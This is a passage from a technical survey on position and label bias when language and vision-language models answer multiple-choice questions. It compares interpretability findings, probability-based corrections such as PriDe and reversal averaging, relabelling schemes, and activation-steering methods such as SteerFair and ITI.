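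Patching the directions used by the winner probe had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, and a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer. The probe can read the winner right after the list, but that signal doesn't control the answer by itself. The model may go back to the individual options for information. A debiasing method might therefore be able to read the choice at the end of the list but not change the answer by editing it there.

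### The attention heads that produce the letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used questions that a model answered correctly whether the right option was at A or at B. They copied only the hidden state of the prompt's last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying it before layer 22 had little effect. Copying it at layer 24 switched the answer, and they traced this effect to a single attention head.

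Wiegreffe and colleagues then traced how the model arrived at the letter by converting the hidden state at each layer into vocabulary scores, as if the model had stopped there. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised the chosen letter's score above the others. Feed-forward layers raised the scores of all four letters together, so they had little effect on which one was chosen. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect. The important layers were largely the same for the colour task, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed similar patterns at other depths.

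This account is compatible with that of Wong and colleagues. Both find that attention carries the answer to the last token partway up the network, but they differ on when the model decides. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the choice to the middle layers at the last token. However, if the model had already chosen while reading the list, their method would detect the choice only once it reached the last token.

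Some of their results also suggest that the correct option's position reaches the last token at an earlier layer than its letter does. When they copied states between a prompt with letters and one with the labels 1 to 4, keeping the correct position the same, the important layer in Olmo was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the symbol found there. With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29.

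*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether models use the correct answer's position to look up its letter. In some of the prompt pairs, both the correct answer's position and the set of letters differed. Suppose the correct answer is listed first in prompt 1 and third in prompt 2. If a patch from prompt 2 into prompt 1 carries the position, the model should output prompt 1's third letter. If it carries the letter, the model should output the letter of prompt 2's correct answer.

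They trained a method to find the part of the hidden state that encodes an option's place in the list. In the best layer, patching that part gave the predicted answer in 88% of ARC-Easy cases for Gemma-2 2B and 84% for Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 74% and 72% when they patched the whole hidden state. In Gemma, the place information appeared in middle layers at the correct option's label, and then at the last token. These tests show that a representation of place can control the answer, which Wong and colleagues' patches at the end of the list did not show.

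In the larger Chinchilla model, Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter" heads that attend from the last token to the right label and copy it. These heads identify a label partly by its position in the list, such as third. But when random capitals replaced A to D, the few directions the team had identified in the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to rely partly on position and partly on the usual letters.

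### Whether "correct answer" features are enough

The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* disputes one version of the first stage, in which a direction in the hidden state at the end of each option encodes how correct that option is, and the model picks the option with the highest score. The post argues that correctness can depend on text the model has not yet read. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model cannot score the first hand until it reads the second. If the question comes after the options, the model cannot score any of the options as it reads them.

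Models can still answer when the options come before the question. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct scored 91.8% on ARC-Easy in this format, compared with 98.6% with the question first. The post lists the attention heads that contribute most directly to the correct letter under each format. The two lists were nearly identical for three combinations of Llama model and task. The author concludes that correctness features can't be the main mechanism, because the same heads work in the options-first format, where such features are impossible.

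The first argument is sound, so the line-break scores can't be the only way a model chooses. The second argument is weaker because heads that contribute directly to the letter act at the end of the computation. If selection and binding are separate, two different ways of selecting an option could pass their result to the same binding heads. The author acknowledges that the method could miss indirect effects. Wong and colleagues showed by patching that changing a correctness score can change the answer when the question comes first, so models may use these scores when they can and otherwise compare the options later.

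### Where selection bias could enter

On the two-stage account, some label bias could enter at the binding stage, leaving the model's original choice readable in its hidden states. This is an inference, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure selection bias, and the patching experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues used only questions the models answered correctly.

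The inference is weaker for position bias, which could already have influenced the choice of content. Binding could also add position effects in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of linked items, such as people and the foods they love, and asked for one item in a group given another. With 20 groups, Gemma-2 2B reliably located the first and last groups by position. For groups in the middle, its position information was too imprecise to separate neighbouring groups clearly, and it relied more on the items themselves. A model choosing from a long list might likewise select the right option but retrieve a neighbour's label, although nobody has tested this on multiple-choice questions.

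Several findings suggest that binding can go wrong. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B leaned towards "A" at layer 20 even on questions it went on to answer correctly. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, changed only the labels on questions about images, while controlling for option order. On one benchmark, the models' average accuracy was 80.1% with lowercase letters and 74.3% with Roman numerals. Accuracy was higher for label sets where certain heads attended much more to one label than to the runner-up. The correlation was 0.93, but it was based on only five label sets, and it concerns how reliably models bind rather than whether they favour one label.

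Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, attribute selection bias in fine-tuned Llama 2 models mainly to weak binding between option labels and their content. When they changed the training target, bias and binding ability moved in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they measured binding ability by how often a model picks the same content across all orders of the options, which is itself a measure of order sensitivity. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about where the bias arises.

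Other results suggest that binding causes few errors. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that many models were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour task but made many mistakes on MMLU and HellaSwag, and concluded that the harder content caused the mistakes. This doesn't rule out a small preference for certain letters, which would change answers only when the options are close. Olmo's scores for the letters were closer together on datasets where it performed worse, so such a preference would have more influence there.

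In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) measured how much correct information inside a model fails to reach its answer. They trained a probe on the last token's hidden state to predict the right option. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but by only 0.2 on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. Reading the last token might therefore correct few errors on ordinary exam questions. The probe could also miss a correct choice that was present at earlier tokens but that bias had overridden by the last one.

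Confirming the inference would require following biased answers through both stages. Researchers could train a winner probe, using shuffled labels, on questions where the model chooses the same content in every cyclic ordering, whether or not that content is correct, so that the probe learns the model's choice instead of the answer key. They could then apply the probe at the end of the list to questions where the answer flips. The bias would have entered after selection if the probe kept identifying the same content while the model's answer changed, and earlier if the probe's output changed with the answer. Flipping questions tend to have close options, which are also harder for a probe to distinguish, so the comparison would need stable questions with equally close options. If a patch that changed only the late, letter-related signal then restored the stable choice, it would show that binding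 had caused the error.

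## Correcting the answer from the output probabilities

Correcting selection bias in the output usually requires only the probabilities of the letters, not the model's weights, so an internal method is worth the extra work only if it does better than these corrections. Asking the model to be fair takes even less work, but there is little evidence that it helps. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

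### Dividing out the label prior

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", treats the probability of each letter as the product of two factors. One is the label prior, the model's general preference for the letter. The other is the content belief, which is how likely the model finds the option listed there. For letter i in ordering I,

P_observed(i | I) = P_prior(i) × P_content(option at i in I) / Z_I,

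where Z_I makes the probabilities add up to 1. A single ordering can't separate the two factors, but rotating the options can. Taking logarithms and averaging over all K rotations gives

(1/K) Σ_I log P_observed(i | I) = log P_prior(i) + (1/K) Σ_j log P_content(j) − (1/K) Σ_I log Z_I.

Each option appears at letter i exactly once, so the last two terms are the same for every letter. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 therefore leaves only the prior.

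Suppose a model has a prior of 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and a content belief of 0.7 for the better of two options. It gives "A" 78% and "B" 22% when the better option is at A, and 39% and 61% when it is at B. The geometric mean of the two "A" probabilities and that of the two "B" probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 2, which recovers the prior of 0.6 and 0.4.

Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior in this way on a small sample of questions, for example 5%, and average the results. They then ask each remaining question once and divide its probabilities by the average prior:

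| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Estimated prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed divided by prior | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The correction changes the answer from A to B. With four options per question and a sample of 5% of the questions, the procedure takes an average of 1.15 passes per question, and it needs no answer key. It takes more computation if the model's interface doesn't provide the probabilities. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them from 100 sampled answers.

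On the 2023 models tested, PriDe's estimate of the prior was stable whether it used 2% or 20% of the questions. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two choices. A prior estimated in one subject area also reduced bias in others, although accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different, such as when a prior from humanities questions was used on ARC.

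PriDe assumes that the content belief and the label prior both stay the same when the options move, and that the prior is similar across questions. A prior estimated from ordinary lists also includes position bias, so it could be wrong for a list with shuffled labels.

Batch calibration estimates the prior more simply, by averaging the model's outputs over many questions. That average can reflect the model's knowledge as well as its bias. If 40% of the correct answers are at A, a good model will give "A" a high average probability, and dividing by that average will penalise correct answers. Ok and colleagues' variant avoids this by averaging each letter's probability over all rotations of the sampled questions. In the two-option example, this gives a prior of 0.58 for "A", close to the true 0.6.

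CalibraEval, a baseline in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), corrects the probabilities with a learned function instead of a fixed prior. The function maps a judge model's observed probabilities to unbiased ones, and learning it also requires no answer key.

### Combining several orders

Another approach is to ask the same question with its options in several orders and combine the answers, for example by a majority vote on the content of the chosen options. If the evaluator always uses the same set of orders and breaks ties by content, the result can't depend on the original order of the options, so the flip rate is zero whether or not the answers are right.

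Cyclic averaging uses the probabilities instead of the votes. The evaluator runs all K rotations and averages the probability that each option's content receives. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities exactly cancels any letter preference that adds a fixed amount to a letter's logit, because every option receives every letter's bonus once. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) uses this method for decision models. Averaging the probabilities cancels such a preference only approximately. Zheng and colleagues averaged probabilities and found that this changed even some confident answers, which PriDe rarely did.

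The reversal product needs only two passes. The evaluator asks the question with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities that each option's content receives, and picks the option with the largest product. With four options, reversal swaps the contents of A and D and those of B and C. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so the total for content at A or D includes the preferences for both A and D, and likewise for B and C.

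The table shows what happens to four kinds of letter preference, measured in logits.

| Preference | Amount added at A/B/C/D | Total for the option first listed at A/B/C/D |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3/1/−1/−3 | 0/0/0/0 |
| Alternating letters | 1/−1/1/−1 | 0/0/0/0 |
| Outer letters | 1/−1/−1/1 | 2/−2/−2/2 |
| A alone | 3/−1/−1/−1 | 2/−2/−2/2 |

A steady drift across positions cancels because an option loses in one order what it gains in the other. A preference for the first and last positions remains because reversal only moves an option from one end of the list to the other. A preference for A alone cancels only partly, leaving a preference for both end positions.

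Ok and colleagues checked this by adding preferences of known shape to their models' stored logits on MMLU. The drift and the alternating preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, while the preference for outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe, with its prior re-estimated after the change, largely removed preferences of every shape. Real models' preferences mix these shapes. On four-option benchmarks, the part that survives reversal averaged about half the size of the whole preference, measured by standard deviation.

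### What the corrections change

Ok and colleagues then compared the methods on the same questions, using benchmarks with at least four options per question. The placement range is again the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters at which to place the correct answer. Rank reversals are pairs of models that swap ranks in at least one rotation. The last column shows the change in the share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation.

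| Method | Placement range (points) | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration, variant | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

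PriDe and the reversal product narrow the placement range by similar amounts, but in different ways. Under PriDe, 3.5% of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, so the flip rate barely changed, but the share of flipping answers that landed on the letter the prior favoured most fell from 34.9% to 22.8%. Under the reversal product, 15.9% of the questions stopped flipping and only 0.9% started.

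This explains the difference in rank reversals. Two models can swap ranks only if reordering the options changes which questions they get right, and PriDe leaves about as many order-dependent answers as before. RStd alone would not reveal the difference between the two methods, because both lowered it from 6.4 to 3.6 points. Other measures can make PriDe look harmful. Guda and colleagues found that, on average, it lowered RStd but raised both CKLD and PBM.

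If PriDe's assumptions held exactly, removing each question's own prior would give the same answer in every order. Ok and colleagues did not determine why so many flips remain. The average prior may be a poor estimate for individual questions, or the probability a model assigns to an option's content may depend on the order. In the second case, correcting for the letters alone could not remove the flips.

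The correction did less harm than the 6.2-point rise in stable wrong answers suggests. In about nine out of ten of the new cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the rotations and their reversals. In about two in five of these cases, the model had been wrong in every rotation before the correction but had switched between wrong options. The number of flipping questions also fell by more than the number of stable wrong answers rose, which implies that the share of questions answered correctly in every rotation grew by about 9 points.

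Consistency across one set of orders also doesn't guarantee consistency across others. Ok and colleagues tested all 24 orders and looked at questions whose answer was stable across the four rotations. Without any correction, the answer to an average of 14.6% of these questions changed in another balanced set of four orders, compared with 4.6% under the reversal product.

The reversal product takes two passes per question and PriDe takes little more than one, so the comparison between them doesn't use equal computation. A single-pass internal method should at least beat PriDe, and one that doubles the computation should beat PriDe followed by the reversal product.

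### When a prior contains useful information

Dividing by a prior helps only if the prior measures bias. Zhang shows how this can fail in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A-OKVQA is a set of such questions whose options vary from one question to the next. For each answer text, Zhang averaged the probability it received over the questions where it appeared. Among texts that appeared at least eight times, this average correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often the text was correct. Dividing by it therefore removed useful information, and each of the four models tested gave 2 to 15 fewer correct answers overall.

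The results were better when every question had the same list of options, such as the breeds in a set of pet photographs or the ten types of land in a set of satellite images. Correcting for the prior added 0.3 to 2.2 points to cyclic averaging on the pets and 1.2 to 4.5 points on the satellite images. This gain may not come entirely from removing position bias, because with a fixed list the first position always holds the same class, so a preference for the position cannot be distinguished from a preference for the class.

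Some methods estimate the prior from inputs without content, since a preference on those inputs can't come from knowing the answer. Zhang replaced the images with plain grey ones and scored each option separately. On the satellite images, correcting the smallest model with this prior raised accuracy by 10.5 points, because the model overpredicted brushland for both grey and real images. Where the preferences on grey and real images differed, the correction lowered accuracy.

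Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, combine both kinds of estimate. They average the letter probabilities on prompts without meaningful content, do the same on a tenth of the real questions, centre each set on zero and take the mean, B. They then correct the logits L:

L′ = L − B × α / (1 + exp(c − τ)).

Here c is the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, a measure of confidence. The defaults are α = 1 and τ = 2, so the correction shrinks as confidence grows. PriDe divides out a prior, but subtracting B does not, because B consists of probabilities rather than their logarithms. At the default settings, the correction changes the gap between two letters' logits by less than one, so it can change only close decisions.

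Close decisions seem to have been common in the weaker of the two models, LLaVA-v1.5-13B. It improved on almost every set of medium and hard questions, most of all on dog breeds of medium difficulty, where it rose from 45.0% to 66.3%. Changes for the stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.8.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, extend the idea of a prior from letters to content. Models often choose a famous person or place over a less famous correct answer. This is not selection bias in the sense used here, because it depends on what the option says. Their method, PopDebias, scores each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and multiplies its probability by

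w_i = 1 − b × popularity_i / (highest popularity in the list).

A regression predicts the strength b from the popularity scores and the model's confidence. Fitting the regression requires the correct answers to about a tenth of the questions, whereas PriDe requires none. A final step moves all the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence but normally leaves the chosen option unchanged.

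When all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, PopDebias raised the accuracy of four models by 20.7 to 34.1 points. PriDe changed it by between −1.5 and +0.9 points, as expected, since it corrects for option letters. But always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100% on this test, so the gains are weak evidence of how PopDebias would perform on ordinary exams. When the correct answer was the most popular option, PopDebias still raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across eight models, so it does not seem to penalise popular answers indiscriminately.

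### Changing the labels

An evaluator can also remove the option letters to prevent bias toward particular letters. Simply deleting them usually lowered accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' tests. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) instead put the same dash before every option and ask the model to write out its chosen answer. A small embedding model, which turns text into vectors for comparison, then finds the option most similar to the reply. The procedure needs one run of the model, adds about 3% to the computation and doesn't require access to probabilities.

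Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, moving the correct answer to each position in turn. Marking the options with dashes instead of letters typically cut the variance in accuracy across positions to a third, and mean accuracy fell only slightly. The variance fell to about a ninth on CommonsenseQA but was practically unchanged on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The dashes leave the options in a list, so a model can still be biased toward a position.

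Part of the improvement also comes from how they used worked examples. On four of the benchmarks, they moved the correct answers in the examples along with those in the test questions, so a model could succeed by copying the letter. To measure this effect, they made questions and options from random words. Guessing would score 25%, but some models had a median score above 95% when the options were labeled with letters. With dashes as labels, several models fell close to 25%, while others stayed near 50%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they left the examples unchanged, and the variance still fell by about half. Neutral labels therefore seem to help even when there is no pattern to copy, but less than the overall figure suggests.

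Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, address a related problem, which is that accuracy depends on the set of symbols used as labels. Llama-2-7B scored 36.5% on MMLU with A to D but 25.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv. Their method, CEDE, works on the model's internals. They first measure how much each attention head's output affects the answer when only the symbols change, and select the 32 heads with the largest effects. For each head, they average its output v over 1,000 questions with four different sets of symbols. They treat this average, v_avg, as the bias, on the reasoning that the parts specific to each answer cancel out, and push the head's output away from it:

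v_new = v + α e (v − v_avg),

where e is larger for heads with a larger effect and α is 20.

CEDE reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst symbol sets on MMLU from 13.6 to 3.7 points, mainly by raising accuracy with Roman numerals to 35.9%. Accuracy with A to D rose only to 38.1%. Accuracy therefore depended less on the choice of symbols, but a model could score equally well with every set and still favour the first symbol in each. Yang and colleagues tested the correction only on Llama-2-7B, and with the same four symbol sets they had used to estimate the bias.

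## Steering activations away from a bias direction

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states or subtracts one while the model runs. It requires access to the model's internals, but it takes almost no extra computation and the model still answers in a single pass. It is hard to find a vector that changes the bias without changing how the model uses the content of the options. CEDE, described above, tries to do this for bias toward option symbols. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed SteerFair, which targets the preference for certain positions in the list and finds its vectors without an answer key.

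SteerFair was tested on three vision-language models from 2023: LLaVA, IDEFICS and InstructBLIP. IDEFICS and InstructBLIP had very strong order biases. On the two-option questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, IDEFICS scored 85.1% when every correct answer was at A and 34.1% when they were all at B. InstructBLIP scored 83.6% and 37.7%, and LLaVA scored 68.2% and 63.2%.

### From a rule to a vector

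Adila and colleagues start by listing simple rules that a biased model might follow. There are m rules for a question with m options, from "always choose the first option" to "always choose the last option". The letters stay in alphabetical order, so each rule corresponds to both a letter and a position.

The next step is to write answers that obey each rule, whether or not they are correct. Under "always choose the first option", the question about the liquid metal gets the answer "A. mercury" in one order and "A. zinc" in the next. Across all the cyclic orderings, each option is the written answer once, so exactly one in m of these answers is correct. The method therefore doesn't require labels for the correct answers.

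Adila and colleagues then run the model on each question together with its written answer and record the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head and each rule, they compute the first principal component of the recorded vectors, which is the direction in which the vectors vary most, so each head has m directions.

Some of these directions may be similar, and similar directions would dominate a simple average. QR decomposition, a standard matrix method, replaces them with m perpendicular directions of length 1, q_1 to q_m. SteerFair averages those:

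ṽ = (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_m) / m.

When the model answers a real question, SteerFair subtracts this vector from the head's output a at the last token, with strength α:

a_new = a − α ṽ.

The method then rescales a_new to the length of a, to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. The subtraction applies only to the K heads whose recorded vectors have the highest average projection onto the first principal component.

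Suppose a head's output is (3, 4), the two perpendicular directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and α is 1. The directions average to (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting that leaves (2.5, 3.5), which has length 4.30. Rescaling it to the original length of 5 gives about (2.91, 4.07).

### What averaging does to the push

Each of the m perpendicular directions contributes only 1/m of its length to the average. With α = 1, SteerFair pushes the activation by 0.5 along each direction when there are two options, but by only 0.25 when there are four. This fits results on ScienceQA, where SteerFair clearly reduced LLaVA's order bias on questions with two or three options and had less effect on questions with more. Adila and colleagues suspect that the averaging causes this weaker effect.

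Raising α would strengthen the push but also disturb the activation more. The average of m perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√m, so pushing by an amount c along every direction moves the activation by c√m in total. With more options, SteerFair therefore has to disturb the head more to counter each rule equally. On VGR, a test of image captions, accuracy fell once α reached 5 and K reached 1,000 heads.

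In the example, suppose the first coordinate measured the model's tendency to choose the first option and the second its tendency to choose the last. The difference between them is 1 both before and after the subtraction, and rescaling increases it to 1.16. Subtracting the same amount from both coordinates would therefore leave the model's preference between the two options roughly unchanged. SteerFair's effect must then have another explanation, such as later layers that respond more strongly to one direction than to the other, or components that don't correspond exactly to the rules.

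QR decomposition also makes the result depend on the order in which the rules are listed. It keeps the first direction and removes from each later direction any component along the earlier ones. From (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it produces (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). In the opposite order, it can produce (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), which average to (0.7, −0.1). The order matters little when the original directions are already close to perpendicular, as they seem to have been on VGR.

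### Which way a principal component points

A principal component defines a line but not which way to move along it. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, notes that if v is a valid first component, so is −v. The sign matters because subtracting v and subtracting −v have opposite effects. If the second direction in the example were (0, −1) instead of (0, 1), the average would be (0.5, −0.5) and the subtraction would give (2.5, 4.5). SteerFair would then weaken one bias and strengthen the other.

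Adila and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sign. QR decomposition adds a second ambiguity, because the perpendicular vectors it returns can also point either way. Software may fix their signs by a convention, but such conventions have nothing to do with bias. Choosing heads by their average projection might favour components that point the same way as the head's typical output, but those components may not point towards the bias. Tuning α and K on held-out questions could reject a setting in which most of the signs were wrong, but it could not correct the sign of an individual head.

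Other researchers fix the sign with contrasting examples. *EasySteer* projects positive and negative examples onto the component and reverses it if the positive ones score lower on average. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reverses it if the positive example scores lower in most of the matched pairs. SteerFair could do the same without an answer key by comparing the answers written under "always choose the first option" with those written under "always choose the last option". Another solution is to remove the activation's whole component along v, which gives the same result for v and −v:

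a_new = a − (a · v) v.

For the activation (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4) with either sign. It would also remove any useful information the head stores along that line.

It is also unclear what the component represents. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the vectors first, which removes anything they all share. The examples in one set all share the rule but differ in the question, the content of the written answer and whether that answer is right. Any of these differences could determine the first component. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the general point that the first component of a set of activations is the direction of largest variance, which may not be the direction a researcher wants to steer in.

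Adila and colleagues present evidence that the heads' activations reflect the rule. On VGR, activations for answers that followed the first-option rule barely overlapped with those for answers that followed the last-option rule. But the most direct way to capture this difference is to subtract the average of one set from the average of the other, which would also determine the sign of the direction.

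### What the results support

Adila and colleagues ran their evaluation on ScienceQA and two sets of yes/no questions about images, VGR and MME. VGR questions are about whether a caption, such as "The cow is eating the grass" or "The grass is eating the cow", is right. MME is a broader benchmark with its own points scale. On ScienceQA, they moved the correct answer to each position in turn. On the yes/no questions, they changed the instruction from "yes or no" to "no or yes".

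The table shows the average result over these orders and its spread (standard deviation). For ScienceQA and VGR, a spread of 0.01 is one percentage point. ITI (inference-time intervention) is a supervised steering method that was tested with 100 and with 500 labeled examples.

| Benchmark, model | Average, unsteered | Average, SteerFair | Spread, unsteered | Spread, ITI-100 | Spread, ITI-500 | Spread, SteerFair |
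|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, LLaVA | 64.28% | 65.46% | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| ScienceQA, IDEFICS | 58.99% | 58.70% | 0.181 | 0.079 | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| ScienceQA, InstructBLIP | 56.32% | 56.92% | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.092 |
| VGR, LLaVA | 71.04% | 71.46% | 0.126 | 0.079 | 0.091 | 0.054 |
| VGR, IDEFICS | 52.59% | 52.07% | 0.151 | 0.286 | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| VGR, InstructBLIP | 51.38% | 50.31% | 0.242 | 0.303 | 0.172 | 0.006 |
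| MME, LLaVA | 1333.43 | 1333.56 | 65.42 | 47.42 | 10.43 | 2.72 |
| MME, IDEFICS | 1044.70 | 1035.83 | 49.92 | 6.00 | 1.78 | 2.39 |
| MME, InstructBLIP | 1175.85 | 1185.93 | 15.09 | 5.58 | 0.75 | 15.03 |

The best evidence for SteerFair comes from LLaVA, whose spread fell from 0.126 to 0.054 on VGR and from 65.42 to 2.72 on MME, with almost no change in the averages. InstructBLIP's spread on MME barely changed, and IDEFICS improved only modestly on ScienceQA.

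InstructBLIP had the smallest spread in the table, 0.006 on VGR, but this is not a success because its accuracy was 50.31%, about what guessing would give. A model that answered "yes" to every question would have a spread of zero and nearly the same accuracy.

The paper's headline figure, 10.86 percentage points, is hard to interpret because the abstract and introduction describe it differently. In the abstract, it is SteerFair's lead over ITI with 100 labels, while in the introduction it is the amount by which SteerFair reduces the models' variability. In the table, it matches the difference in spread between SteerFair and ITI with 100 labels, averaged over the six ScienceQA and VGR rows. SteerFair lowered the spread by an average of 9.3 points compared with the unsteered models. Its accuracy was only 2.0 points higher than ITI's on average.

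SteerFair finds its directions without labels, but the results in the table come from tuning, which needs them. Adila and colleagues searched 54 combinations of α and K and kept the one that performed best on a validation set, where measuring either accuracy or spread requires the correct answers. They also tried the method without tuning, with α = 1 and every head included. LLaVA's spread on VGR then fell even further, to 0.023, but its accuracy dropped by 4 points to 67.03%. On ScienceQA, its accuracy dropped by 2.3 points.

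Adila and colleagues got the lowest spread when they used between 300 and 1,000 unlabeled questions to find the directions. With fewer than 100 or more than 1,000, the first component accounted for less of the variation in the activations. They suggest that larger samples made the component noisier.

Adila and colleagues did not compare SteerFair with subtracting random vectors, so some of the change in spread could come from disturbing the heads in any direction. They also did not compare it with corrections to the output. Their objection that such corrections need several passes for each question does not apply to prior correction with PriDe, which takes little more than one. They report results for each order but not how often the answer to the same question changed between orders, so it is unclear whether SteerFair reduced the flip rate or just distributed the flipping answers more evenly.

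### Steering with labels

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced ITI in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models more truthful. They took questions paired with answers labeled true or false, and for each attention head they trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output at the last token. The probe for the best head in LLaMA-7B was 83.3% accurate, while those for many other heads did no better than chance.

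ITI then changes only the heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, it finds the vector θ that points from the average output for false answers to the average for true answers. It adds this vector at every token the model writes:

a_new = a + α σ θ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. The labels determine which average is which, so the sign is never in doubt.

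Li, Patel and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the vector. On TruthfulQA, unsteered LLaMA-7B gave answers that were both true and informative 30.5% of the time. Steering with the difference between the averages raised this to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's direction and 31.2% for a random direction. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from unlabeled pairs of true and false answers, reached 33.4%, but they needed labels to choose the sign because the direction was as likely to point towards falsehood as towards truth. A drawback of stronger steering was that the model replied "I have no comment" more often.

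In Adila and colleagues' experiments, SteerFair had a smaller spread than ITI in seven of the table's nine rows when ITI used 100 labels, but ITI had the smaller spread in five when it used 500. This supports their claim that SteerFair performs about as well as ITI with 500 labels, but ITI is a weak baseline for this task. It steers towards correct answers instead of away from a position, and with 100 labels its spread was larger than the unsteered model's in four of the six ScienceQA and VGR rows.

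Supervised steering vectors can also accidentally encode a preference for a letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined vectors derived from two-option questions about a model's behaviour. For some behaviours, the vector worked better when the intended answer was at A, and for others when it was at B. Computing the vector from both orders of every question should reduce this problem, and SteerFair's cyclic orderings already do this.

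### Transfer to other questions

If the vectors represent order bias in general, they should also work on benchmarks they weren't derived from. Adila and colleagues tested this by swapping the vectors between VGR and MME.

| Benchmark, model | Spread, unsteered | Spread, own vector | Spread, exchanged vector | Average, unsteered | Average, exchanged vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGR, LLaVA | 0.126 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 71.04% | 73.19% |
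| VGR, IDEFICS | 0.151 | 0.060 | 0.144 | 52.59% | 52.76% |
| VGR, InstructBLIP | 0.242 | 0.006 | 0.212 | 51.38% | 50.10% |
| MME, LLaVA | 65.42 | 2.72 | 56.54 | 1333.43 | 1305.57 |
| MME, IDEFICS | 49.92 | 2.39 | 11.35 | 1044.70 | 1060.94 |
| MME, InstructBLIP | 15.09 | 15.03 | 54.78 | 1175.85 | 844.37 |

The exchanged vectors lowered the spread in five of the six cases, but by a large amount in only two. In the sixth, InstructBLIP lost 331 points on MME and its spread more than tripled. The paper concludes that the directions generalise, but both benchmarks consist of yes/no questions about images, so the test does not cover a different number or format of options.

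Weak transfer is common in steering, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists it among the technique's known limits, along with worse text at high strengths. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better on datasets where the activations for the two behaviours were clearly separated.

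### Newer ways to find the direction

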